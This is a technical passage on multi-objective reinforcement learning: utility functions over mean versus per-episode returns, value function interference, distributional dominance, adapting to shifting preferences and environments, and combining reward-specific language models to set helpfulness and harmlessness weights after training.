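De las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weighting in the middle of a single Tetris episode of 1,000 steps. For the first 500 steps, combinations and fast drops had equal weight and rotation had none. They then moved all the weight to rotation, and after a short delay the agent began rotating pieces much more often, without further training. They attribute the delay to the network's memory of earlier steps. One episode with such an extreme change shows that switching is possible, but not how reliably it works, whether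 the agent would respond to a small change, or how close its play after the switch came to the best possible for the new weighting.

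## Which preferences a stored set can serve

Suppose that training has gone well and the agent can carry out any trade-off in its set. Whether users can now choose their preferences freely depends on five premises:

1. Everything the user will care about is one of the objectives.
2. The user never prefers less of an objective.
3. Only mean returns matter to the user.
4. The set holds a best policy for this user.
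5. The user can state a weighting, or recognise the preferred outcome in a list.

If all five hold, the user gets the best policy without further training. Each of them fails for some fairly ordinary users.

### Concerns that no objective measures

Suppose the teleporter in Space Traders burns expensive fuel, but fuel use was not one of the objectives. A trader who later runs short of fuel has to avoid the teleporter, and the fastest policy that does so is DD, which takes 12.61 units of time. But the algorithm deleted DD because IT and TI, which both use the teleporter, are safer and faster. The trader cannot recover DD by changing the weights on success and time.

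In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to trade an animal's safety against production. They propose that such a system should detect when it is too uncertain about which trade-off people want, then pass the decision to a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time to do either, and people can only review the system's action afterwards.

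This proposal helps only if animal safety is already among the objectives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent can learn about rewards that currently have no weight, so designers can include an objective in case someone needs it. Including more objectives makes the sets larger, but adding one after training also causes problems.

### When more is worse

Hayes and colleagues note that people who live beside a reservoir want the water level to stay within a certain range. Suppose one policy gives farmers 10 units of water and keeps the lake at 4 metres on average, while another gives them 9 units and keeps it at 3 metres. If the water level is an objective, the first policy dominates the second, so the non-dominated operator deletes the second, even though residents who want 3 metres would choose it.

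A designer can avoid this by rewarding closeness to the desired range instead of height, but then someone must specify the range before training. Including the level twice, once with its sign reversed, is more flexible. The two policies become (10, 4, −4) and (9, 3, −3), and neither dominates the other. The set can now serve any preferred mean level. However, one policy can dominate another only if their mean levels are equal, so the operator deletes very little.

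Animals also have targets of this kind. Vamplew and colleagues describe how taste receptors, signals from digestion and detectors in the blood together regulate how much salt an animal eats, because both too little and too much are harmful.

Even with the level counted twice, the stored number is a mean. A policy that leaves the lake at 1 metre in half the years and at 5 metres in the rest satisfies nobody, but its mean level is exactly 3 metres.

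### Average outcomes and single outcomes

Let G be the return vector of one episode, u the user's utility function, and E the average over episodes. The two ways of judging a policy are then

SER = u( E[G] )

ESR = E[ u(G) ]

A stored value vector is the mean return, E[G], so it is enough to calculate the utility of the mean return (SER) for any utility function u. Calculating the mean utility of returns (ESR) generally requires more information. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a daily commuter, who may want time, cost and comfort to balance over many days (SER) or on every journey (ESR).

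For a weighted sum the two are equal, because

E[ w · G ] = w · E[G]

A user whose utility is a weighted sum therefore loses nothing when the algorithm stores only means, but other users can lose a lot. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem with two actions and three objectives x, y and z, where y and z are always negative and the utility is 2x − yz.

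| Action | Possible returns | ESR | Mean return | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), equally likely | 9 | (7, −3, −3) | 5 |
| Second | always (8, −3, −3) | 7 | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |

Both outcomes of the first action are worth 14 − 5 = 9, but their mean is worth only 14 − 9 = 5. This user never prefers less of an objective, since yz shrinks as either cost shrinks, but they do prefer one large cost and one small cost to two medium ones.

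The first action's ESR value of 9 cannot be calculated from its stored mean, because a third action that always returned (7, −3, −3) would have the same mean but be worth 5. The second action's mean also dominates the first's, so an algorithm that compares means would discard the first action, which is the one this user wants.

The same thing can happen in Space Traders. Suppose a customer pays the trader 60 for getting home within 8 units of time, and also covers the cost of the trader's time on those trips. On every other trip, the trader earns nothing and loses 1 per unit of time. Under TD, the trader gets home in 8 units with probability 0.765, fails immediately with probability 0.15, and fails after 7 units with probability 0.085. The average profit is

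0.765 × 60 − 0.085 × 7 = 45.3

DT succeeds as often as TD, but more of its failures come late, and its average profit is 45.0. TT earns 43.4, and the remaining policies are too slow to earn anything. TD is therefore the best policy by a small margin, although White's recursion deleted it because DT's mean return dominates it. DT's mean is better partly because its successful trips take 6 units instead of 8, but this trader doesn't benefit from the shorter time.

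### Value function interference

Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference. It occurs when an agent averages different returns into one vector and then cannot tell which action the user would prefer. They tested for it on the two-action problem with a Q-learner that stores one vector per action. For each combination of learning rate and exploration rate, they ran 100 trials of 500 episodes. Of all the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less, only one ended with the correct action.

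Very high learning rates worked better because they keep the stored vector close to the latest return, and each possible return is worth 9. But Vamplew and colleagues think such high rates are unlikely to work in more complex random problems.

Interference can also occur in a deterministic environment. In their second problem, the agent first goes left or right. On the left, it chooses between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which are both worth 9. On the right, it chooses between (8, −3, −3), worth 7, and (0, −5, −5), worth −25. The best plan is to go left and take either action. But Q-learning usually breaks ties at random, so the stored value of going left drifts toward the average, (7, −3, −3). The agent then goes right, because that average is worth only 5 and the better action on the right is worth 7.

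More precisely, the stored vector moves along the line between the two left-hand returns. At a fraction f of the way along, its utility is

9 − 16f + 16f²

This is above 7 only if f is less than about 0.15 or more than about 0.85. Intermediate learning rates failed most often, because each update tends to leave the vector in between. The problem can't arise with a single reward, because tied actions have the same value and averaging their values changes nothing. It can't arise with a weighted sum either, because every point on the line between two tied vectors has the same score.

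Breaking ties by a fixed rule instead of at random reduced failures. When the agent always took the lower-numbered of two tied actions, 1,493 fewer trials ended with the wrong policy, almost 30 per cent of all trials. Always taking the higher-numbered action gave 1,385 fewer, so the choice of rule mattered much less than removing the randomness. Under some settings most or all trials still failed, and Vamplew and colleagues suspect that the agent's choice of best action kept changing while its estimates settled. When one of the left-hand actions was made worse by 0.0001 on the first objective, almost every trial succeeded.

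They expect algorithms that learn many policies to suffer from interference as well. This is right for the random problem, as the deleted action shows. In the deterministic problem, however, Pareto Q-learning would store (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) separately, because neither dominates the other, and the user could apply the utility function to each. A preference-conditioned network that stores one vector per action can still suffer from interference if its utility function is not a weighted sum.

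### Storing distributions instead of means

Röpke and colleagues respond by storing the whole distribution of returns for each policy, so that a user can calculate ESR for any utility function. They show why this is needed with the example of a patient choosing between two treatment plans. Plan A is equally likely to give (1, 0), effective but uncomfortable, or (0, 1), comfortable but useless. Plan B always gives (0.45, 0.45). Plan A's mean of (0.5, 0.5) dominates plan B's. But the patient wants a balance and multiplies the two numbers in each outcome, so plan A is worth 0 and plan B 0.2025.

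To decide which distributions to delete, they need a new form of dominance. Let F(v) be the probability that a policy's return is no better than v on any objective. A policy π distributionally dominates another policy π′ if

F_π(v) ≤ F_π′(v) for every v

and if, on at least one objective considered alone, the corresponding inequality also holds everywhere and is strict somewhere. Roughly, the better policy is never more likely to fall short. Neither treatment plan dominates the other in this sense. In Space Traders, the rule keeps TD as well as the five policies on the Pareto front, because the chance of failing after at least 6 units is 0.085 under TD and 0.135 under DT.

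A policy that distributionally dominates another also has a better mean, so the new set always contains the whole Pareto front. For ESR, the guarantee is narrower. Röpke and colleagues prove that the dominating policy is better only for problems with two objectives and for users with

∂²u / ∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0

This condition means an improvement on one objective is worth less when the other is already high. The patient's utility function does not meet it, because extra comfort is worth more when the treatment works.

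The algorithm could delete the policy the patient prefers, as an example adapted from Röpke shows. One policy returns (2.1, 4) with probability 2/3 and (4.1, 2) with probability 1/3. Another returns (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4) with equal probability. The first distributionally dominates the second, so the algorithm would delete the second. But the patient prefers the second, because the product of the two objectives averages 9.3 under it and 8.3 under the first.

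Röpke later acknowledged that the standard definition of dominance for distributions of vectors is stricter. Under that definition, the better policy must be at least as likely to land in every set of outcomes that contains every improvement on its members, such as "at least 4 on both objectives". In the example, only the second policy ever returns at least 4 on both, so the stricter rule would keep it. Röpke retains the weaker rule because it is much easier to check and leaves fewer policies.

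The learning algorithm, DIMOQ, adapts Pareto Q-learning. It estimates the transition probabilities from 50,000 random walks and then freezes them, because every small change in the estimates would create a new batch of distributions. It also rounds the distributions and merges similar ones when a set grows too large. Röpke and colleagues tested it on random problems with two objectives, five of each size. The last two columns show the average share of the learned set that belongs to each smaller set.

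| Problem | Policies in the learned set | Mean running time | On the Pareto front | Best for some weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 1 minute | 39.9% | 36.1% |
| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 17 hours | 3.4% | 1.3% |

Because of the merging, these are not the sizes of the exact sets. A further test deletes any policy that a mixture of other policies distributionally dominates. It still left 53 per cent of the set on the largest problems.

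The extra policies helped in one of the random problems, where Röpke compared the best policy on the Pareto front with the best in the larger set. A user who multiplies the two objectives got 34.87 from the front and 49.59 from the larger set. A user who looks only at the worse objective got 5.37 and 6.49. Neither user meets the theorem's condition, so distributions can help even where the guarantee does not apply, though this is only one problem. The larger set is also a considerable burden for such a small environment, and few people could compare 639 distributions by eye.

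A simpler solution works if the designer can foresee the user's concern. In Space Traders, a separate objective could give the agent a reward of 1 for getting home within 8 units of time. The mean of that reward is the probability of meeting the deadline, so a set of means is enough for a user who cares only about that probability.

### Whether the set holds a best policy

A complete Pareto front for the permitted kind of policy contains a best policy of that kind for every user who satisfies the first three premises. Algorithms often store less, as the trader's client found when a tolerance removed DI. A convex coverage set also leaves out DI, and how much that matters depends on how common weighted-sum preferences are. Röpke cites several studies in which people's preferences did not fit a weighted sum, including studies of travellers balancing time, cost and comfort, and of farmers weighing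 profit against risk and debt.

### Finding out what the user wants

A list of value vectors makes some choices easier to discuss. Hayes and colleagues consider a robot that has broken a vase. An agent with a single reward can report only that swerving to avoid it would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can object to the estimate or to the weight given to the dog's safety.

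Users who can't state a weighting can often compare two options. In Space Traders, a user with a weighted sum who prefers TI to II must value a success at less than 90 units of time, and one who also prefers TI to TT must value it at more than about 66.7. Two answers are enough to find the best policy. With two objectives, each comparison of neighbours on a convex front shows which side the best policy is on, so about ten questions would be enough for a front of 1,000 policies.

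Learning systems usually collect a different kind of judgement, in which a person sees two recorded stretches of behaviour and says which is better or that they are equally good (*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies what such comparisons can identify when utility is a weighted sum, and calls them a much weaker signal than reward vectors.

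In Space Traders, users with k = 60, 80 and 100 would give identical answers to every question comparing single missions, although their best policies are TT, TI and II. A mission either succeeds or fails, and none takes longer than 22 units of time, so anyone who values a success at more than 22 units prefers any successful mission to any failed one, and the faster of two missions with the same result. Users' occasional mistakes might help tell them apart, if people err more often when two options are close in value. Otherwise the questions have to be about averages or probabilities.

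*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a weighting of the objectives to each question. The person judges which recording is better under that weighting, and the answers train a model that predicts a separate reward for each objective. The model could supply missing reward signals for a multi-objective agent. But the method assumes that people can judge by a weighting that may not be their own, and it does not explain how users would find theirs.

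A group's preferences are even harder to serve. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* warns that a single reward learned from many people's comparisons can reflect the majority's preferences but not a minority's conflicting ones. It also cites a result showing that a common way of learning such rewards can violate a preference everyone shares.

A user who does state a weighting may get it wrong. If the true weighting is w and the stated one is w′, the agent delivers a policy with value V′ instead of the best value V. Since V′ scores at least as well as V under w′, the loss satisfies

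w · (V − V′) ≤ (w − w′) · (V − V′)

A small error in the weights therefore causes a small loss in score. Suppose a trader's true k is 80, for which TI is best. Stating 60 leads to TT and a loss of 1.7 units of time, while stating 100 leads to II and a loss of 1.5. The behaviour changes much more than the score, since II takes 22 units and TI takes 8.5.

Small mistakes in stating a preference matter more when it includes a threshold. A client who needs a success chance above 0.88 but asks for one above 0.84 gets TI, which is unacceptable to them. Errors in the stored values have a similar effect. Vamplew and colleagues took ten policies from a version of Deep Sea Treasure, raised all their estimated values by the same amount, and tried 1,000 random settings of each utility function. The increase never affected a choice based on a weighted sum, since every score rose equally. For users with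 a time limit, even a tiny increase led to many wrong choices, and larger ones made almost every choice wrong. With a limit of 13 steps, for example, one increase moved a policy that takes 14 steps from eighth place to first. The Tchebycheff method was more sensitive to the increases than the weighted sum but less sensitive than the time limit.

### Whether one number is enough

Storing a set of value vectors would be unnecessary if a single reward could express everything a user wants. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". Unlike Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent all goals, theirs concerns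 the abilities that arise from pursuing any one goal.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case of a vector, with one entry, and that combining several rewards into one discards information. They give the example of a self-driving car trained on a fixed combination of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel prices rise sharply, its designers have to change the reward and retrain it, whereas a car with a stored set of policies can switch to another immediately. They also argue that a single reward is unsafe for very capable systems, because designers are unlikely to specify it correctly on the first attempt and people disagree about what it should be.

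They concede that a single reward can produce some abilities, including learning and imitation, and that an agent might develop several internal goals from one external reward, as animals did under natural selection. They also grant that the difficulty of designing a good reward doesn't refute a theoretical hypothesis.

Each side is right about what a single reward can express, but for a different kind of user. Silver and colleagues are right about users who care about ESR, because the agent can receive u(G) as one reward at the end of each episode. Maximising the expected reward then maximises ESR, including for users who seek or avoid risk, though the agent needs to keep track of the rewards so far.

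Under SER, by contrast, some users have preferences that no single reward can represent. In the earlier one-state example, two policies achieve (30, 0) and (0, 30), and a coin toss between them achieves (15, 15) on average. A user who judges the mean return by its worse objective gives the coin toss 15 and the other two policies 0. But with any single reward, the coin toss scores the average of the two policies it mixes, so it can never rank above both, as it does for this user.

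Vamplew and colleagues also mention users who rank objectives in strict order. In general, no single number can represent such a ranking, but in a small problem a large weight often gives the same choice. For example, a trader who puts safety before any amount of time would choose II, and so would anyone with k above 90.

Designers can also answer the argument about changing fuel prices with a single reward, by training a preference-conditioned policy on the weighted sum. But the agent then can't reuse its experience for other weightings.

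A user who fixes a weighted sum before training doesn't need a stored set, and Hayes and colleagues agree that conventional methods are enough in that case.

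## What happens when preferences shift

Users' preferences may change between missions, during a mission, or while the agent is still learning. Adapting to a new weighting between missions can take almost no extra work. Users may also start to care about something that none of the objectives measure, which can require another round of learning.

Most shifts take little work to adapt to because the weighting doesn't affect how the environment behaves. When the weighting changes, every transition and reward vector the agent has recorded stays correct, and only the scores need updating.

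### A new weighting between episodes

If the agent has a convex coverage set and the user's utility is a weighted sum, the user only has to select again from the set when preferences shift. When k rises from 80 to 100 between two missions, the trader switches from TI to II. Hayes and colleagues note that operators don't need to take the agent out of service to do this.

An incomplete set may not contain the best policy for the new weighting. Suppose the agent has learned only II and TT, and k is 80. These score 58 and 57.8, so simple selection gives II. Generalised policy improvement can often do better. For each stored policy π, it needs a vector Q^π(s, a) for every state and action, which is the mean return from taking action a now and following π afterwards. In state s, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

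max w · Q^π(s, a), over all stored policies π

The scores at planet A for k = 80 are:

| Route out of A | Then follow II | Then follow TT |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 58 | 56 |
| Direct | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| Teleport | 59.5 | 57.8 |

The highest score is 59.5, so the agent teleports to B, where it applies the rule again. The routes home score 70 (indirect), 64.1 (direct) and 68 (teleport), so it takes the indirect route. The agent has followed TI, the best policy for k = 80, without training for that weighting.

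If the stored values are exact, the new policy is never worse than the best stored policy. The agent could achieve its chosen action's score by taking that action and then following the policy that gave the score. It later departs from that policy only for an action with a higher score, so departing never lowers the expected score.

However, the new policy isn't always the best one. If the agent has learned only TT and k is 92, the rule leads to TI, which scores 69.7, while II would score 70. Errors in the values can also break the guarantee. Suppose that in the first example the agent estimates a 0.95 chance of success for going out directly and then following II, when the true chance is 0.9. That option then appears to score 61.5, so the agent follows DI, whose true score of 57.5 is lower than that of either stored policy.

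### Choosing which weightings to train on

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule to decide where more training would help. Its algorithm, GPI-LS, considers only corner weights, which are the ends of the weighting range and the points where the best stored policy changes. It can do this because an earlier theorem shows that the largest loss always occurs at a corner. At each corner, GPI-LS compares the best stored policy with the policy that generalised policy improvement would produce, and it trains next where the gain is largest.

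In Space Traders, the algorithm would find II and TT at the two ends of the range. They tie at about k = 79.3, where both score 57.3. At that corner, generalised policy improvement gives TI, which scores 58.9, so the algorithm trains there and adds TI to its set. The new corners are at k = 66.7 and k = 90. Neither offers a gain, and once training there finds nothing better, the algorithm stops with a convex coverage set.

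An older method ranks the corners by the largest improvement that might be possible. Alegre and colleagues argue that these estimates are often far too optimistic, so the agent spends time on weightings where it has little to gain. Their measure counts only improvements the agent is guaranteed to achieve if its values are accurate.

They also limit the loss for a weighting on which the agent has never trained. With discount factor γ, the loss is at most

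2 (r d + δ) / (1 − γ)

Here r is the length of the largest reward vector, d is the distance to the nearest trained weighting, and δ is the largest error in the stored policies' scores. If r is 1, γ is 0.9, d is 0.05 and the stored policies are optimal, the loss is at most 1, and no policy can score above 10. The limit is useful only when the trained weightings are close together.

On Deep Sea Treasure, with 4,000 training steps per round, GPI-LS quickly brought its largest loss over all weightings close to zero. The envelope method stayed worse and varied more between runs, and the older method settled on a set that included suboptimal policies. GPI-LS did poorly on the same problem in the IPRO comparison because that test also counted the treasures that no weighted sum favours. On a hopping robot that trades speed against jump height, GPI-LS had a higher expected utility than an evolutionary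 method given ten times as much experience. All these results concern weighted sums, and Alegre and colleagues leave other utility functions to future work.

### A change partway through an episode

Suppose a trader with k = 100 takes the indirect route out of A, as II requires. On arrival at B, the trader learns that the shipment has become less important, and k falls to 50. The routes home now score 40 (indirect), 37.1 (direct) and 42.5 (teleport), so the trader teleports. Over the whole mission, the trader has followed IT, which is worth (0.85, −12). TI dominates it with (0.85, −8.5), even though each of the trader's choices was the best one for the weighting at the time.

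Changing course at B was still right, because at k = 50 IT scores 30.5 and II would have scored 28. By then, the trader had already used 12 units of time. Teleporting both ways would have scored 36.1, so not knowing about the change at A lowered the trader's score by about 5.6 units.

A trader who expects such a change can prepare for it. Suppose k will fall from 100 to 50 with probability p, and the trader judges the mission by the final k. The indirect route out of A then scores 78 if k stays the same and 30.5 if it falls, while the teleporter scores 76.5 and 36.1. The teleporter is better if p is above about 0.21. This calculation assumes that a unit of time matters equally in both cases. If the weights sum to one in each case instead, the threshold falls to about 0.12. Planning therefore requires both a forecast of the weights and a decision about how to compare scores before and after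 the change.

*Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* includes the forecast in the problem by combining the state and the current preference into one larger state. Planet B would become two states, one with k = 100 and one with k = 50, and an ordinary learner could account for the risk of a change when choosing a route at A.

Switching can also have drawbacks. In the military purchasing example, Hayes and colleagues mention the expense of winding down one production line and starting another, the need to retrain personnel, and a period when the forces are out of balance. A stored set accounts for these drawbacks only if the states and rewards include them. For example, a half-complete submarine programme has to be a different state from one that has not begun.

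### What the agent needs to know when it switches

White's recursion gives a set of vectors at every state, so the trader at B can drop the old target vector and select a new one. An agent that stores only a few complete policies may have more trouble, because the policy for the new weighting may never have visited the current state and so had little chance to learn what to do there. Preference-conditioned networks have the same weakness if training rarely combined that state with that weighting, although the Tetris agent described earlier did change its play within an episode.

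With a weighted sum, the agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every action's score. This is not true of other utility functions. Suppose that when the trader reaches B, the client says it will pay only for missions that finish within 16 units of time. If the trader came by the direct route, 6 units have passed, and the indirect route home takes 10 and is certain to succeed. If the trader came by the indirect route, 12 units have passed, and only the teleporter can meet the deadline. The best action at B depends on the time already used, so the agent has to track that time.

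Vamplew and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add the rewards collected so far to each action's Q-value before applying the utility function. Siddique and colleagues use the collected rewards to make a policy fairer. For example, if one person has received a reward of 3 and another has received nothing, an agent that cares about the worse-off person should help the second person next, even if the current state looks the same as before.

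When the utility function applies to averages over many missions, the trader needs more than the collected reward to choose correctly at B, as the earlier example with a threshold of 0.88 showed. The right choice also depends on how often each route out fails. Suppose the client lowers the threshold to 0.8 while the trader is at B, and wants the fastest option that meets it. The trader should then teleport home if it took the indirect route out, take the direct route home if it took the direct route out, and take the indirect route home if it teleported out.

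### Weights that drift during learning

An agent may have to serve its user before it has learned a full set of value vectors. In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) proposed storing a small number of policies and improving them as the weights change. When given new weights, the agent uses them to score the stored value vectors, starts from the policy with the best score and continues learning. Because its Q-values are vectors, the agent can apply the new weights to the whole table at once.

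Suppose the trader has learned II and TT when k becomes 80. It starts from II, which scores slightly higher than TT. In the rescored table for II, teleporting out of A has the highest score, so the trader switches to TI almost immediately. Natarajan and Tadepalli argued that a few policies can cover infinitely many weightings, and supported this with experiments on network routing and a version of Buridan's ass, in which a donkey cannot choose between two piles of food.

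Their method used tables. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) studied the same situation with neural networks that learn from images, in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They judged agents by regret, which is how far an episode's weighted return falls below the best possible. Every poor episode during training adds to regret, and preparing for weightings that never occur does not reduce it.

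The main proposal was a network that receives the weighting as an input. It trains on each stored step twice, once with the current weighting and once with a randomly chosen earlier one. The first update helps the agent adapt, and the second preserves what it has learned for other weightings.

Abels and colleagues also added a second replay buffer, which keeps whole episodes with widely varying returns. An ordinary buffer keeps the most recent experience, so after a long period with expensive fuel it may contain hardly any trips that collected ore. The second buffer keeps whole episodes because a missing step can prevent the value of a final reward from reaching the earlier states.

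They tested the agents on Minecart, where seven regions of the weighting space each have a different best policy. In one schedule, the weights jumped to random values every 50,000 steps, and in the other, they moved steadily toward a random target that changed every ten episodes. The table gives the average regret per episode over ten runs (lower is better).

| Agent | Rare jumps, ordinary buffer | Rare jumps, diverse buffer | Steady drift, ordinary buffer | Steady drift, diverse buffer |
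|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, current weighting only | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Separate stored networks | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Weighting as input | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Weighting as input, no updates for earlier weightings | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |

The separate networks follow Natarajan and Tadepalli's approach. They did well when the weights changed rarely, and in the last 250,000 steps their regret with the diverse buffer was 0.063, about the same as the conditioned network's 0.068. When the weights drifted steadily, they did worse than the simplest agent. No network had time to learn accurate values before the weights changed, so the agent kept old policies whose values were overestimated and discarded better new ones.

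Training on earlier weightings mattered most when jumps were rare, because the network had plenty of time between them to overfit to the current weighting. With an ordinary buffer, leaving out this training raised regret from 0.253 to 0.347. Under steady drift, the training made little difference on Minecart because the changing weights already provided variety. The diverse buffer likewise helped every agent when jumps were rare but hardly helped under drift.

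More recent methods are designed to learn for several preferences from the start. *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (2025) considers networks of small connected devices, where routine monitoring should save energy but an emergency alert must get through. The algorithm learns several Q-tables in parallel, each for a different preference, and interpolates between them to handle a new preference. It needs no retraining or central controller when priorities change.

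Pareto Q-learning avoids part of the problem because its updates do not use weights, so changes in the weights cannot corrupt its sets. But someone still has to decide how the agent behaves while the sets are incomplete, and an agent that explores for the benefit of future users may serve the current one badly.

### A concern that no objective recorded

The trader who had to avoid the teleporter could not recover DD by changing the weights on success and time. A user who only wants to save fuel can have the same problem. Suppose a solar wind blows outward along the indirect route, so the trip out uses 2 units of fuel and the trip home uses 9. The direct route uses 5 units each way and the teleporter 8, and the trader burns the fuel for each leg on departure. ID then uses the least fuel, 2 + 5 = 7 units, but it is not one of the five stored policies. Of those, II uses the least, at 11 units.

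No weighting of success and time selects ID, because DI is just as safe and faster. Flying the stored policies again with a fuel gauge would measure how much fuel each one uses, but it would not uncover ID.

The agent can still reuse much of what it has learned. If it kept its transition counts and average rewards, as Pareto Q-learning does, those remain correct. It only has to measure the fuel used on each of the six legs and run the recursion again with three objectives. The set of undominated vectors then grows from five to eight. Of the nine policies, only TD is dominated, because DT is just as safe, takes less time and uses very slightly less fuel.

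Generalised policy improvement can also recover a policy that the original set discarded. The agent could estimate how much fuel it would use if it took each route and then followed II. From A, the estimates are 11 for the indirect route, 13.1 for the direct route and 15.65 for the teleporter. From B, they are 9, 5 and 8. An agent that cares only about fuel would therefore go out indirectly and return directly, which is ID. The method needs fuel data for routes that II never takes, and in a larger problem it guarantees only that the new policy uses no more fuel than II.

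If the agent kept neither a model nor its old experience, it has to collect new data. Old experience helps only if it contains enough information to work out the new reward. For example, a log of routes is enough to calculate fuel use if each route always takes the same amount of fuel, but not to work out how frightened the passengers were.

A change in the user's patience raises a similar difficulty, because the discount factor is normally fixed before training. Barrett and Narayanan suggest giving each reward component its own discount factor. A designer could record the same reward twice, with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and let the user choose how to weight the two after training. A reward ten steps away keeps about 0.35 of its value under the first factor and 0.001 under the second, so weights of 0.5 each would give it about 0.17. The designer still has to choose the two factors before training.

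### When the environment changes instead

Hayes and colleagues distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the environment, which also affects single-objective agents. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023) consider poor adaptation to a changing environment a major drawback of multi-objective methods, because the procedures for building a coverage set assume a fixed one.

Suppose the pirates stop attacking ships on the way home, so the direct route from B always succeeds and is worth (1, −8). The front at A changes as follows:

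| Old policy | Old value | Replacement | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | (1, −22) | ID | (1, −20) |
| DI | (0.9, −14.5) | DD | (0.9, −12.7) |
| TI | (0.85, −8.5) | TD | (0.85, −6.8) |

DT and TT stay on the front. The algorithm had correctly deleted all three replacement policies under the old probabilities, so a user who selects again from the old list will miss them, whatever weights they use.

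Only one route has changed, so the agent can keep its estimates for the other five legs. It must relearn the direct route home and then pass the new values back to A. How long this takes depends on how it averages. Suppose it has flown that route 1,000 times and succeeded 900 times. At k = 100, the direct route home becomes the better choice once its estimated chance of success exceeds 0.98. Reaching that estimate takes about 4,000 more successful flights with a running average over all flights, but only about 160 with a constant learning rate of 0.01. The constant rate adapts faster because it gives recent flights more weight, which is also why it gave Ding and colleagues noisy estimates.

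The agent must also keep trying the direct route, because a trader who follows II never returns that way and, without exploration, would not discover that the pirates had gone. A replay buffer can slow the discovery further, because it still contains old flights with attacks. If only the preferences had changed, the same buffer would still be valid.

Yang and colleagues' FP2 network handles unfamiliar weightings without further training, but for a new robot they train it further on a small number of recorded episodes. During this extra stage, they adjust only the central part of the network, so that it keeps what it has already learned about trade-offs. They test this by training on five simulated robot environments and holding back a sixth.

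## Choosing reward weights for a language model after training

Developers train many language models on several rewards too. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Kimi k1.5 learned from automatic checks of its answers, a network that scores responses, and a length-based reward with an explicit weight in the total. For an assistant, the usual two objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. A thorough answer to a dangerous question scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, and a refusal does the reverse. Users want different balances between the two, so setting the weights after training would again be useful.

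*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the rewards arrive when the response is complete. Because nearly every text is a new state, methods for choosing a language model's reward weights after training do not store sets of value vectors or pass them from later states to earlier ones. They train one or a few models and apply the weights differently.

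### The best model for a weighting

The rewards usually come from reward models, networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. Their scores are imperfect, and a language model that only maximises them can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Training therefore includes a penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. For a given prompt, training maximises

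E[ w · r(y) ] − b E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y, r(y) is the vector of rewards, and π_ref is the reference model. Both averages are over the model's own responses. The second average is the divergence between the model and the reference model, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient b sets the size of the penalty.

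To find the best model, define

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) exp( w · r(y) / b ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for w · r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

b log Z − b × (divergence of π from π_w)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is best when the divergence is zero, so the best model is π_w itself.

The best model for a single reward has the same form, with rᵢ in place of w · r. Raising two such models to their weights and multiplying them gives

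π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ ∝ π_ref(y)^(w₁ + w₂) exp( (w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y)) / b )

The weights sum to one, so the right-hand side is proportional to π_w(y). So in principle, a developer can train one model per reward and then calculate the best model for any weighting.

Suppose a model can give only two responses, an answer or a refusal. The model trained for helpfulness gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the one trained for harmlessness gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.490 and √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.374. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.57 for an answer and 0.43 for a refusal. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.8 raises the probability of an answer to 0.72. The change is gradual because the divergence penalty, like Lu and colleagues' entropy bonus, gives each weighting a single best policy.

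The formula requires every model to be trained with the same reference model and the same b. If the harmlessness model were trained with twice that b, its reward would have half the intended influence on the product.

### Combining models while they generate text

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this formula to generate text. Multiplying the probabilities of every possible response is infeasible, so the method multiplies the models' probabilities for each candidate next token and picks the token with the highest product.

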